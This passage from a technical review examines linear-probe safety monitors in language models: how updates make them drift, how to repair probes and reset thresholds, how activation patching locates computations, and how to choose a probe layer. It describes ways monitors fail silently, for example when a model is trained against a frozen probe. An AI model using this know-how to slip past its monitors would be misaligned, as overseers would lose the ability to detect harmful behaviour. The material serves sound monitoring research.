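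Probes on generated text are less stable. By the 20th generated token, 2.8% of verdicts had changed, mainly because rounding sometimes led the model to pick a different token, after which the rest of the response differed too. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size made the text of the two runs diverge by that point in 25% of cases. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of the cases where the text had diverged, but in only 0.15% of those where the tokens matched. A developer who compares a monitor before and after an update should therefore run both models on the same stored text, so that ordinary differences in wording are not mistaken for drift.

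Rounding may matter more for safety monitors than for these tasks, which are fairly easy and don't need a very low false-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall changed by up to 0.34 points, still far less than the 3.3 to 11.7 points that Duan's monitors lost.

A change of number format can also break a monitor completely. Float16, another 16-bit format, can only represent numbers up to 65,504, and the activations of Gemma-3-4B exceeded that limit. Every activation Khatri recorded from the middle of the network onwards was invalid.

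### Predicting which monitors will fail

A company with many monitors and many fine-tuned versions of a model may want to know which combinations to check first. Duan trained statistical models to predict the change in a monitor's AUROC before running the updated model. The inputs were the monitor, the layer, the type of update, and measurements from the old model, such as the probe's AUROC and the distance between the average positive and negative activations.

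The comparison was with simple averages, such as the average change for the same monitor and type of update. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes when the predictor had no training data on one update, monitor, model or family of updates:

| Left out of training | Best simple average | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
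| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

When a developer can recheck only 30% of the cells, using the predictor to choose them finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler methods do. The result is weakest for a new model, where the gain of 0.03 fell short of the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance. The study had only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and predict the other.

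A developer with only a few monitors has little use for such a predictor, because running the stored, labelled test prompts through the new model takes minutes and gives each monitor's actual AUROC.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

Refitting a probe needs labelled examples, which a developer may no longer have or may not be allowed to keep. Duan tested a repair that needs none. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, which gives pairs of activations h and h′, and looks for a matrix A and a vector c such that

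A h′ + c ≈ h

for all pairs. (Duan's version has only the matrix.) The old probe then reads A h′ + c instead of h′. Since w · (A h′) = (Aᵀw) · h′, this amounts to a new probe with weights Aᵀw and bias b + w · c, which the developer has found without any labels.

In the earlier example, an update moved a flag from the second entry of the stream to the third, so the old weights w = (0, 1, 0) no longer detected it. Fitting the map A on ordinary prompts makes its second row (0, 0, 1), because the new third entry corresponds to the old second one. Aᵀw is then (0, 0, 1), the same weights that refitting the monitor would have found.

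Duan tried this on 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe didn't need repair, and the map repaired the other 111:

| Monitor | Cells | Needed repair | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 54 | 51 | 51 |
| Harmfulness | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| High-stakes | 54 | 24 | 24 |
| Refusal | 54 | 9 | 9 |

A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. This was a lenient standard, and the actual recoveries were much better. The privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the harmfulness probes ended slightly above their original 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the improvement came from the real correspondence between the two models.

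Each row of the map A has as many unknowns as the residual stream has entries. If a model has width 3,584 and the developer has fewer than 3,584 prompts, many maps fit every pair exactly, and most would work badly on new text. The developer then needs more prompts or a penalty on large entries in A. The repair also requires the old model's activations, so developers should store them or keep the old model before switching.

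### Why the map can't recover a signal that has moved

Duan assumes that the two models have the same architecture, so that layer 12 of one corresponds to layer 12 of the other. The map can then correct changes in direction, scale and offset, but it cannot recover information that is missing from the new activation. After layer 2 of toy model T, "pipe bomb" and "bath bomb" have the same activation, so any map, linear or not, sends both to the same point and the AUROC stays at 0.5.

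The mathematics doesn't require the two layers to have the same number. A developer could pair layer 2 of E with layer 5 of T, where the flag is present, and the repair would work. But the developer would then have to search for the right layer, and comparing the candidates reliably takes labelled examples. A linear map also can't help if the signal is present at the layer but can no longer be decoded linearly.

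The map can fit well overall and still lose the signal a monitor needs, because minimising the total error favours the directions in which activations vary most. This may happen if the monitored property is rare in the unlabelled prompts or affects the activations only slightly. A few stored, labelled examples are enough to catch it.

### Why the threshold needs its own repair

Repairing a probe's ranking is not enough if, as in the earlier example, an update has shifted its scores past the threshold. These are some of the results from Shire and Kim, who set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts in the old model:

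| Update | AUROC | Change in false positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 0.917 → 0.911 | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | × 0.055 | 74% → 37% |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 0.973 → 0.976 | × 5.9 | 71% → 90% |
| OLMo-2-7B, first fine-tuned version to the next | 0.986 → 0.986 | × 1.05 | 83% → 84% |

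The second row shows the most dangerous failure, in which the monitor caught half as many harmful prompts after a routine version update while its AUROC hardly changed. It also raised fewer false alarms, which would have made it look better. The study's four later post-training steps, applied to models that already had some fine-tuning, did little damage. Running the same weights on two types of GPU changed the false-positive rate by at most 0.3% of its value, so hardware didn't cause the large changes.

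To reset the threshold, the developer runs about 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and picks the score that 1% of them exceed. In all nine tests on the first group of updates, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting works only if the stored prompts resemble the prompts the monitor will score. Shire and Kim cite a study of other models in which resetting failed to restore the rate when the benign prompts came from a different population.

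A map between activations doesn't replace this step. Shire and Kim tested two ways of fitting one. A regression that penalized large entries in the map kept AUROC high, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map limited to rotations, the rate was off by that much in 13 of the 27. One likely reason is that a map fitted on typical prompts reproduces extreme activations less accurately, and a 1% threshold depends on those extremes.

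To decide whether a threshold needs resetting, a developer could count how many of the 1,000 benign prompts now exceed it. But the expected number is only ten, so chance matters a lot. Shire and Kim use the mean and standard deviation of all the benign scores instead, before (μ₀, σ₀) and after (μ₁, σ₁) the update:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Here T is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so G estimates the ratio of benign prompts flagged after the update to those flagged before. If benign prompts' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the update changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the same threshold flags about 4.8%, and G is about 4.8.

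Shire and Kim raised an alarm when G was at least 2 or at most 0.5. This rule caught 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and it raised no alarm in 90% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2% of those large changes.

### Longer training

LoRA adapters are small updates, but *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested probes on models whose weights all kept changing. The models were eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on templated short stories, and the probes read details such as a character's name after layer 4. After another 1,500 training steps, the old probes performed close to chance in all three runs.

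A map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored the probes completely, so the information was still there. The method also worked for six pairs of models trained from different random starting points, where a probe from one model had been useless on the other. So in these small models, the details were readable at the same layer in every run, although the directions had nothing in common. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the models had also stretched and mixed the directions.

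Such fast decay may occur only in small models trained from scratch. The probes that still worked after DeepSeek's training on 800,000 examples suggest that directions last much longer in large pretrained models.

Dingeto also describes a signal that further training did remove. An extra training objective for Pythia-160M let a probe after layer 6 tell whether each of 64 common words had appeared recently. New probes at that layer had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. When training continued without the objective, AUROC fell to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps and to 0.79–0.81 within 2,000, close to that of a model never trained with the objective.

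Dingeto refitted the probes at every checkpoint, so drift can't explain the decline, and no map would have reversed it. Altering the activations at that layer barely changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that later layers weren't using the signal. One would expect training to discard such a signal. Applying the extra objective at every tenth step was enough to keep the AUROC at 0.85–0.90.

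In another experiment, a training objective that pulled each activation towards a simplified reconstruction of itself also reduced the accuracy of refitted probes. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone. But the models predicted text as well as before, so they may still have been getting the information elsewhere, such as from the earlier tokens where the details first appeared. Probes at other layers and positions would be needed to distinguish relocation from loss.

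### When developers train a model against the probe

Using a probe's score to train the model, for example to make it less harmful, is a harder test of the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes such training on Mistral-7B, Qwen3-14B, and a Llama 3 8B model without its usual refusals. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for 30 to 50 steps and rewarded responses that the probe scored as harmless or honest.

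With a frozen harmfulness probe, the model kept answering harmful requests, but the probe's scores for both harmful and benign responses soon fell until almost all were below its boundary. The two groups remained separable, so AUROC alone might not have revealed the problem, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would have flagged almost nothing.

When the researchers instead kept updating the probe as the model changed, the probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° during training. The models became less harmful, and Qwen3-14B's score on the MASK honesty test rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

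Training against probes didn't hide the properties from new ones. This table gives the AUROC of probes refitted from scratch after training with updated probes:

| Model and property | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.85–0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |

The harmfulness results were about the same after training with frozen probes. A developer who has trained against a probe can therefore still monitor the property, but needs a new probe.

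These numbers come from the best layer in each model, so they mainly show that the signal wasn't lost everywhere. The researchers also refitted harmfulness probes at every layer, and the results stayed high almost throughout. The exception was a variant that replaced the training probe with a newly fitted one after every step. Probes at some later layers then performed worse, while the best layer stayed close to its original level. Refitting a monitor at one of those later layers would recover only part of the loss, so the developer would have to move it to another layer.

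The probes for dishonesty also did much worse on text unlike their training data. On MASK, their AUROC was 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

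## Finding where a computation takes place

When refitting a probe at the old layer doesn't repair a monitor, the developer has to find out where the model now performs the computation. Probes alone can't show this, because they also detect information that the model never uses. Researchers therefore change activations and measure the effect on the model's output. The standard method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another.

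### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the Louvre prompt and save the model's activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP at one token, with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
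4. Repeat this for every layer, component or position of interest.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the scan does not detect parts of the model that do the same thing in both, such as identifying the text as English. Copying activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model represents the language.

To measure the change, researchers often use the logit difference (LD), which is the model's raw score for one answer minus its score for another. *Test, then Route* (2026) turns this into a fraction:

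R = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_donor − LD_base)

The donor run supplies the activation and the base run receives it. R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it moves the logit difference (LD) all the way to the donor's. Suppose LD is the score for refusing minus the score for complying, and it is 4 for "pipe bomb" and −2 for "bath bomb". If a patch from the "pipe bomb" run into the "bath bomb" run raises LD to 2.5, R is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

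A patch that breaks the model can look like a partial success. If it leaves the model with no preference between the answers, LD is 0 and R is 0.33. *Test, then Route* guards against this with a second measure, which counts an answer as changed only if the two answers still have a combined probability of at least 30%.

### Telling model E from model T

In toy model E, an n-gram table adds the flag u at the second word before layer 1. In T, an attention head in layer 5 does so. Suppose that in both models a layer after layer 6 reads the flag at the second word and makes the model refuse. With "pipe bomb" as the donor and "bath bomb" as the base, a scan would give these values of R:

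| What the researcher copies | E | T |
|---|---|---|
| Stream at the first word, after layer 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stream at the second word, after layer 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Stream at the first word, after layer 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stream at the second word, after layer 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output of the layer-5 head at the second word | 0 | 1 |

Changing the first word's stream has no effect in E because the table looks up the tokens themselves. In T, the deciding information is at the first word through layer 4 and at the second word from layer 5 on. The last row shows which head moves it.

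Training probes at every layer would also show that, at the second word, the flag appears in an earlier layer in E than in T. But because "pipe" and "bath" are each as common in harmful phrases as in harmless ones, the probes would find nothing at T's first word, even though patching there reverses the model's answer. Probes also can't show whether the model uses the flag. If layer 6 wrote a spare copy of the flag into an entry that no later layer reads, a probe on that entry would score 1.0, but patching the entry would change nothing.

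The choice of prompts matters too. A researcher who compared "pipe bomb" with "bath salts" would learn nothing about the flag, because the model refuses both.

Patching can also compare two versions of a model. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes copying activations from a specialised model into its base model while both process the same input. This only makes sense if the two models still share roughly the same activation axes, so it suits a fine-tuned model better than one trained from scratch.

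### What a single patch can miss

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Copying activations from the normal prompt into an altered one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary for it.

An invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows how the direction of patching affects which components it finds. One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. If the altered prompt replaces both words, restoring the head's original output doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Only restoring the neuron does. Patching activations from the altered prompt into the original finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings, because disrupting any of them breaks the circuit.

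Disrupting components one at a time works less well when several can do the same job. Some models have backup heads that become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head appeared less than a third as important as it was. A computation may also have no single main location, as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues for the recall of facts.

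Patching one component at a time can also miss interactions. A head that raises the logit difference by 0.5 may contribute more or less once an earlier head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compared patching two attention outputs separately and together in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they were looking for showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when they patched both together. But when they directly measured an interaction between two heads in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run.

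Even a successful patch may not show which component does the computing. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, studied small networks whose modules exchange messages. To answer "Where is the football?", one module can send the name of the person holding it and a second can look up where that person is, or the first module can send the location itself. Two models that differed only in their training data each used a different method. Both gave the same results when the researchers measured accuracy, switched off the message channel or used ordinary patching. He and Wu told the models apart by swapping in messages for which the two methods would give different answers. A probe that reads locations from the message would work in only one of these models.

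### Tracing a probe's score

The effect of a patch can be measured inside the model as well as at its output. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) measures how much a patch restores the model's internal representation of a whole word. For a monitor, the natural quantity to measure is the probe's score.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace that score back through the model with a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. It relies on transcoders, which are extra networks trained to approximate the output of an MLP as a sum of a few features:

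MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here f₁ is how active the first feature is on a given text, d₁ is the vector that feature adds to the residual stream, and b is a constant vector. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as insults about someone's intelligence.

A linear probe's score is w · h plus a constant, and h is a sum, so each feature directly adds f(w · d) to the score. A feature with f = 3 and w · d = 2 adds 6. The method then traces what activated that feature, step by step back to the input. This produces an attribution graph, a network of features linked by their contributions. Earlier attribution graphs usually showed why a model produced its next token. A graph that targets the probe's score can show why a toxicity probe responds to a quoted insult, even if the model's next word is harmless.

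For each prompt, the researchers built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph, or in both. The table gives the average probe score in Gemma-2-2B, with the share of prompts on which the next token changed in brackets:

| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
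|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues call this a double dissociation: one set of features affects the probe but hardly affects the output, and another does the opposite. (The reasoning scores were negative from the start, so removing features moved them up towards zero.)

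The result was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by 29% and changed a quarter of the tokens, whereas removing the shared features lowered it by 93%. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, and removing its probe-only features had almost no effect.

The dissociation is partly a result of how the researchers chose the features. They selected the output-only features because these were missing from the probe's graph, so removing them should not change the score. Calling the result a dissociation also understates how much the shared features matter. For toxicity, removing about 166 of them lowered the score slightly more than removing about 190 probe-only features did.

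The division could still help a developer judge how long a monitor will keep working. Further training is more likely to preserve signals that the model uses, so a probe that relies on shared features may last longer. But the experiment covered only the next token, and a probe-only feature may affect the model's output later in the response.

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph predicts how accurate a probe is. They summarised the graphs for each concept and layer of Gemma-2-2B with 35 measurements, such as how concentrated the contributions were. A statistical model trained on these measurements predicted probe accuracy with a Spearman correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline given only the layer.

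The correlation of 0.91 may be too optimistic, because the training and test sets could contain neighbouring layers of the same concept, whose graphs are very similar. A harder test is to predict a concept absent from the training data. The correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma, but ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 across concepts in Llama. A developer already needs labelled examples to train the probe, so holding some of them back is an easier way to measure its accuracy. The graphs are more useful for finding out what a probe responds to.

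### Readable information that the model doesn't pass on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, provide an unusually clear case of a probe pointing to the wrong mechanism. They trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in another base B. The digit at position D, counting from zero on the right, is

y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is about 15.9, so the answer is 15. The models were 99.8% accurate on combinations of numbers and bases they had not seen.

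Linear probes on the token for D explained 96% of the variation in the quotient N / Bᴰ, but the positions where the model writes its answer were reading D from that token, not the quotient. The researchers tested this by replacing what those positions read from D's token with the corresponding information from another prompt. When the other prompt had a different N or B, the answer never changed, even though the quotient was different. When it had a different D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time.

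Probes could already recover much of the quotient before training, so some of that information came from the architecture and input encoding. Darade and Thorat don't rule out that the model computes a quotient at the answer positions. But a monitor for the quotient on D's token would read information that this route doesn't carry forward.

A component can pass several causal tests and still not carry the computation a researcher is looking for. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing five heads from a Qwen model damaged its ability to add and subtract times. Probes could decode task information from the heads, and restoring the most important one while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

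Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.21. Copying the activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the first increase is not evidence that the head carries the instruction to add. The head was carrying something broader about the prompt.

None of the heads Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly, although the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The instruction may also be spread over many heads or stored elsewhere. A developer who finds a head that seems to carry harmful intent should make the same comparison, using a donor prompt with a similar format but harmless intent.

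### Why attribution graphs can miss attention

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard attribution graphs show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended where it did. This is because the method holds each head's attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, so that contributions add up.

In toy model T, the whole computation is the choice of where the head attends. A graph for "pipe bomb" would trace the flag to "pipe", because the head copies u from that word. It would attribute none of the flag to "bomb", because "bomb" affects only where the head attends. A graph for "bath salts" would likewise trace the flag to "bath". A developer might conclude that the model treats "pipe" and "bath" as dangerous words, when each is dangerous only in the right pair. Concept-Targeted Attribution also fixes the attention weights,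 so it would be misleading in the same way if applied to a probe on T's flag.

Ameisen and colleagues found the problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Activation patching doesn't have this limitation, because the model recalculates its attention after the patch. If a researcher takes the residual stream at "salts" in "bath salts" after layer 4 and copies it into "bath bomb", T's head attends to "bath" and writes the flag.

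*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to cover part of what they had left out. An attention head computes its score for a position by multiplying a query by a key. If the residual streams at both positions are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In T, the pair "bomb" and "pipe" would contribute +10.

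The researchers tested this on a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which Haiku normally completes with "Sally". Some heads attend to "Sally" partly because of a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that feature from the keys of these heads, Haiku predicted generic aunts' names instead.

A score doesn't fully explain where a head attends, because positions compete for attention, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important competitors. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, splitting the space of queries and keys into a few readable components.

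### From a location to a layer for the monitor

For a monitor designer, the most useful result of a patching scan is the earliest layer where the information reaches the position the monitor reads. In T, this is layer 5.

A linear probe may start working at a later layer than the one patching identifies. If an earlier head in T had only copied the first word's identity to the second position, patching there would restore the refusal, but a linear probe would score 0.5 until a later step combined the two words. The designer therefore has to train probes at the layer patching identifies and at later ones.

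The earliest useful layer can also come well before the layer where a signal grows fastest. Palit and colleagues built their toxicity graphs at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, counting from 0, because the average probe score rose most steeply there. But two features in the first layer, which respond to insults and swear words, already predicted much of the score. Probes could also detect toxicity from early layers. A monitor that must act quickly could read one of those layers, although it might depend heavily on particular words.

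Finding where a signal arrives doesn't show how long it lasts. A scan that stopped at layer 6 would miss an MLP in layer 8 that erases the flag. The computation could also move in the next version of the model. Repeating the scan after every update would take a lot of compute, since 32 layers and 20 token positions require 640 patched runs for each pair of prompts, although faster approximations exist. A developer can limit repeat scans to monitors that still perform badly after refitting at the old layer.

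## Choosing one layer to read

Patching can show the earliest layer where a signal reaches the position a monitor reads, but the signal is often easier to decode some layers later. To find the best layer, developers usually run a layer sweep, training a probe at every layer and comparing the results. Collecting the data takes little compute because one run of the model on a text produces the activations of all its layers. In a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, storing every layer's activations for one token position at 16-bit precision takes about 1.3 MB per text, or 13 GB for 10,000 texts.

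### How to run a layer sweep

A good sweep needs labelled examples from several unrelated sources. For a monitor of harmful requests, the training prompts might come from two public datasets, the validation prompts from a third dataset by different people, and the test prompts from real conversations. The developer then takes three steps:

1. Fit a probe at every layer on the training prompts.
2. Score all the probes on the validation prompts and pick a layer.
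3. Score the probe at that layer once on the test prompts.

The validation prompts should come from an unfamiliar source because a probe can learn quirks of its training data, and some layers make this easier than others. These invented results show what can go wrong:

| Layer | AUROC on unused prompts from the training sources | AUROC on a new source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.985 | 0.86 |
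| 18 | 0.980 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.970 | 0.84 |

A developer who looked only at the training sources would pick layer 2 and get an AUROC of 0.71 on new text, when layer 18 would have given 0.90.

The separate test set matters because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect when an AI agent has just read a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email, web page or other outside source. They trained the probes on eight combinations of environment, attack and system prompt, and rightly tested them on 16 in which all three were new. But they also used those 16 combinations to pick the layer they reported for each model, so the AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 are probably a little too high. For real use, they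 suggest choosing the layer on a small separate set.

### Choosing among layers that score the same

Bajwa and Poesio chose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. They split the training data into five parts, keeping the two halves of each contrasting pair together, and scored each part with a difference-of-means probe trained on the other four. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, this method gave layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and layer 20 for high-stakes situations.

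For deception, the rule had little basis for choosing a layer, because the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1 at layers 12 and 13. Among the layer 12 probes, the best AUROC was 0.992 on a new set of deceptive answers built much like the training data, but only 0.706 on a new set of role-played lies. Layer 16 or 20 might have done better on the role-played lies, but the training data was too easy to reveal such a difference between layers.

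When many layers tie, a developer who expects to update the model is probably safer choosing the middle of the range than the start. If an update delayed the deception signal by two layers, a probe at layer 12 could lose it, while one at layer 15 would still be late enough to detect it. The earliest layer has an advantage if the system must act before the model finishes processing a token, but few monitors need to be that fast.

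### The best depth in different studies

The clearest evidence on depth comes from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 base model. The statements came in pairs, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". These are the results with 100,000 training labels:

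| Model | Layers | Best layer | Depth | Layers from the end | AUROC gain over the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 67% | 8 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 64% | 10 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 75% | 9 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 68% | 9 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 65% | 17 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 70% | 19 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 80% | 16 | 0.018 |

In all seven models, AUROC peaked before the last layer. This may be because the final layers prepare the prediction of the next token, which doesn't require the model to keep a clear record of whether the previous statement was true. The first layer was close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.60.

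Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found no such regularity for hallucinations. Their probes read the model's activations just before it answered a trivia question and predicted whether the answer would be wrong:

| Model | Best depth | AUROC before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9% | 0.62 |
| Pythia-160M | 45% | 0.48 |
| Pythia-410M | 0% (embeddings) | 0.63 |
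| Pythia-1.4B | 47% | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 59% | 0.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 0.63 |

These depths deserve much less weight than those for truth, because Roy and colleagues had only 500 questions per model. At that sample size and an AUROC of about 0.6, a single measurement has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, so chance could easily determine which layer scores highest. In Pythia-160M, the probe did no better than guessing, so its best layer is meaningless.

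The result for Pythia-410M is especially doubtful. The probe read the last token of the prompt. If every prompt ended with the same token, its embedding would be identical for all 500 questions and no probe could beat 0.5. The prompts may have ended in different tokens, but Roy and colleagues say a fault in how they extracted the activations could also explain the result.

### Fraction of depth or distance from the end?

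A developer who can't run a full sweep may want a rule of thumb. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, suggest counting back from the last layer. They trained hallucination probes on three sizes of Qwen3, using trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. These are the median best layers over the three datasets, for probes that read the model before and after it wrote its answer:

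| Model | Layers | Best layer before the answer | Best layer after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 19 (68%, 9 from the end) | 19 (68%, 9 from the end) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 (69%, 11 from the end) | 25 (69%, 11 from the end) |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 53 (83%, 11 from the end) | 57 (89%, 7 from the end) |

Before the answer, the median best layer was always 9 to 11 layers from the end, while its relative depth rose from 68% to 83%. But each median comes from only three values and hides large differences between datasets. After the answer, the median best layer was 15 layers from the end for trivia, 9 for mathematics and 3 for medicine.

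Wu and Wei's results for truth suggest the opposite. The best layer was 8 to 10 layers from the end in the four smaller models and 16 to 19 in the three larger ones, but its depth stayed between 64% and 80% of the model's layers. A developer who placed a truth probe 10 layers from the end of the 72B model would read layer 70 instead of layer 64.

The best layers for prompt-injection probes fit neither rule. Dong and colleagues found that the best layer was 7 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B (29% of depth, 17 layers from the end), 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B (6%, 30 layers from the end) and 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B (28%, 46 layers from the end).

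### Why no single depth works everywhere

The task alone can change the best layer a lot. Bajwa and Poesio used the same model and method for three behaviours, and the best layer ranged from 12 to 20 of 32. They suggest that more complex properties become readable in later layers. Their deception examples were short statements of fact that gave the probe a median of six tokens to read, while the high-stakes examples described whole situations and had a median of 58. The sycophancy examples were also short, but some replies agreed with true claims, so the probe had to combine the reply with whether the claim was true. Three behaviours in one model aren't enough to establish a rule, but the explanation fits how transformers build up information over several layers.

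The studies also read different tokens. Wu and Wei's probes read a formatting token after the statement, which holds no information about the statement until attention brings it in. Bajwa and Poesio averaged over the tokens of the text itself, where some of the evidence is present from the start. Token position also mattered within Mrykhin and Malykh's study. For medical questions, the median best layer was 9 from the end when they read before the answer and 3 from the end when they read after it.

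Comparing models is hardest for hallucinations because the labels depend on each model's answers. GPT-2 Small answered 13% of the trivia questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 64%, so the same question could count as a hallucination for one and a correct answer for the other. Roy and colleagues' seven probes therefore had somewhat different tasks on the same questions.

In the two studies that used Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer was at 68% of depth for truth and 85% for hallucination. One study used the base model and the other used a version trained to follow instructions, so the task may not explain the whole difference. A developer could start looking for a truth signal at around 70% of depth, but the best layer for another property may be elsewhere.

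### Vocabulary shortcuts in early layers

A sweep can pick an early layer because the probe there has learned which words go with which label. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, encountered this problem with models that turn written instructions and camera images into robot movements. They took ordinary kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and added either a harmless reason or a harmful one, such as burning a cat's paws. The harmful reasons came in three versions: implied, stated as a fact, and announced bluntly. They trained the probes on the blunt and harmless versions of four tasks and tested them on all the versions of a fifth.

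When the search could use any layer, it picked the token embeddings in four of five runs on a robot model called OpenVLA-OFT. It also favoured the input end of a second robot model, π0.5. The AUROC there was 0.96 to 1.00, about the same as that of a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order.

This is no coincidence, because the probes averaged activations over all the tokens of the instruction. With n tokens whose embeddings are e₁ to eₙ, a linear probe on the average computes

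w · (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + b = (w · e₁ + … + w · eₙ)/n + b

Each token therefore adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of its position or context. A probe on averaged embeddings is a bag-of-words classifier. It can learn to associate "burn" with harmful requests, but it can't distinguish a request to burn a cat's paws from a request to stop the cat from burning them if both use the same words.

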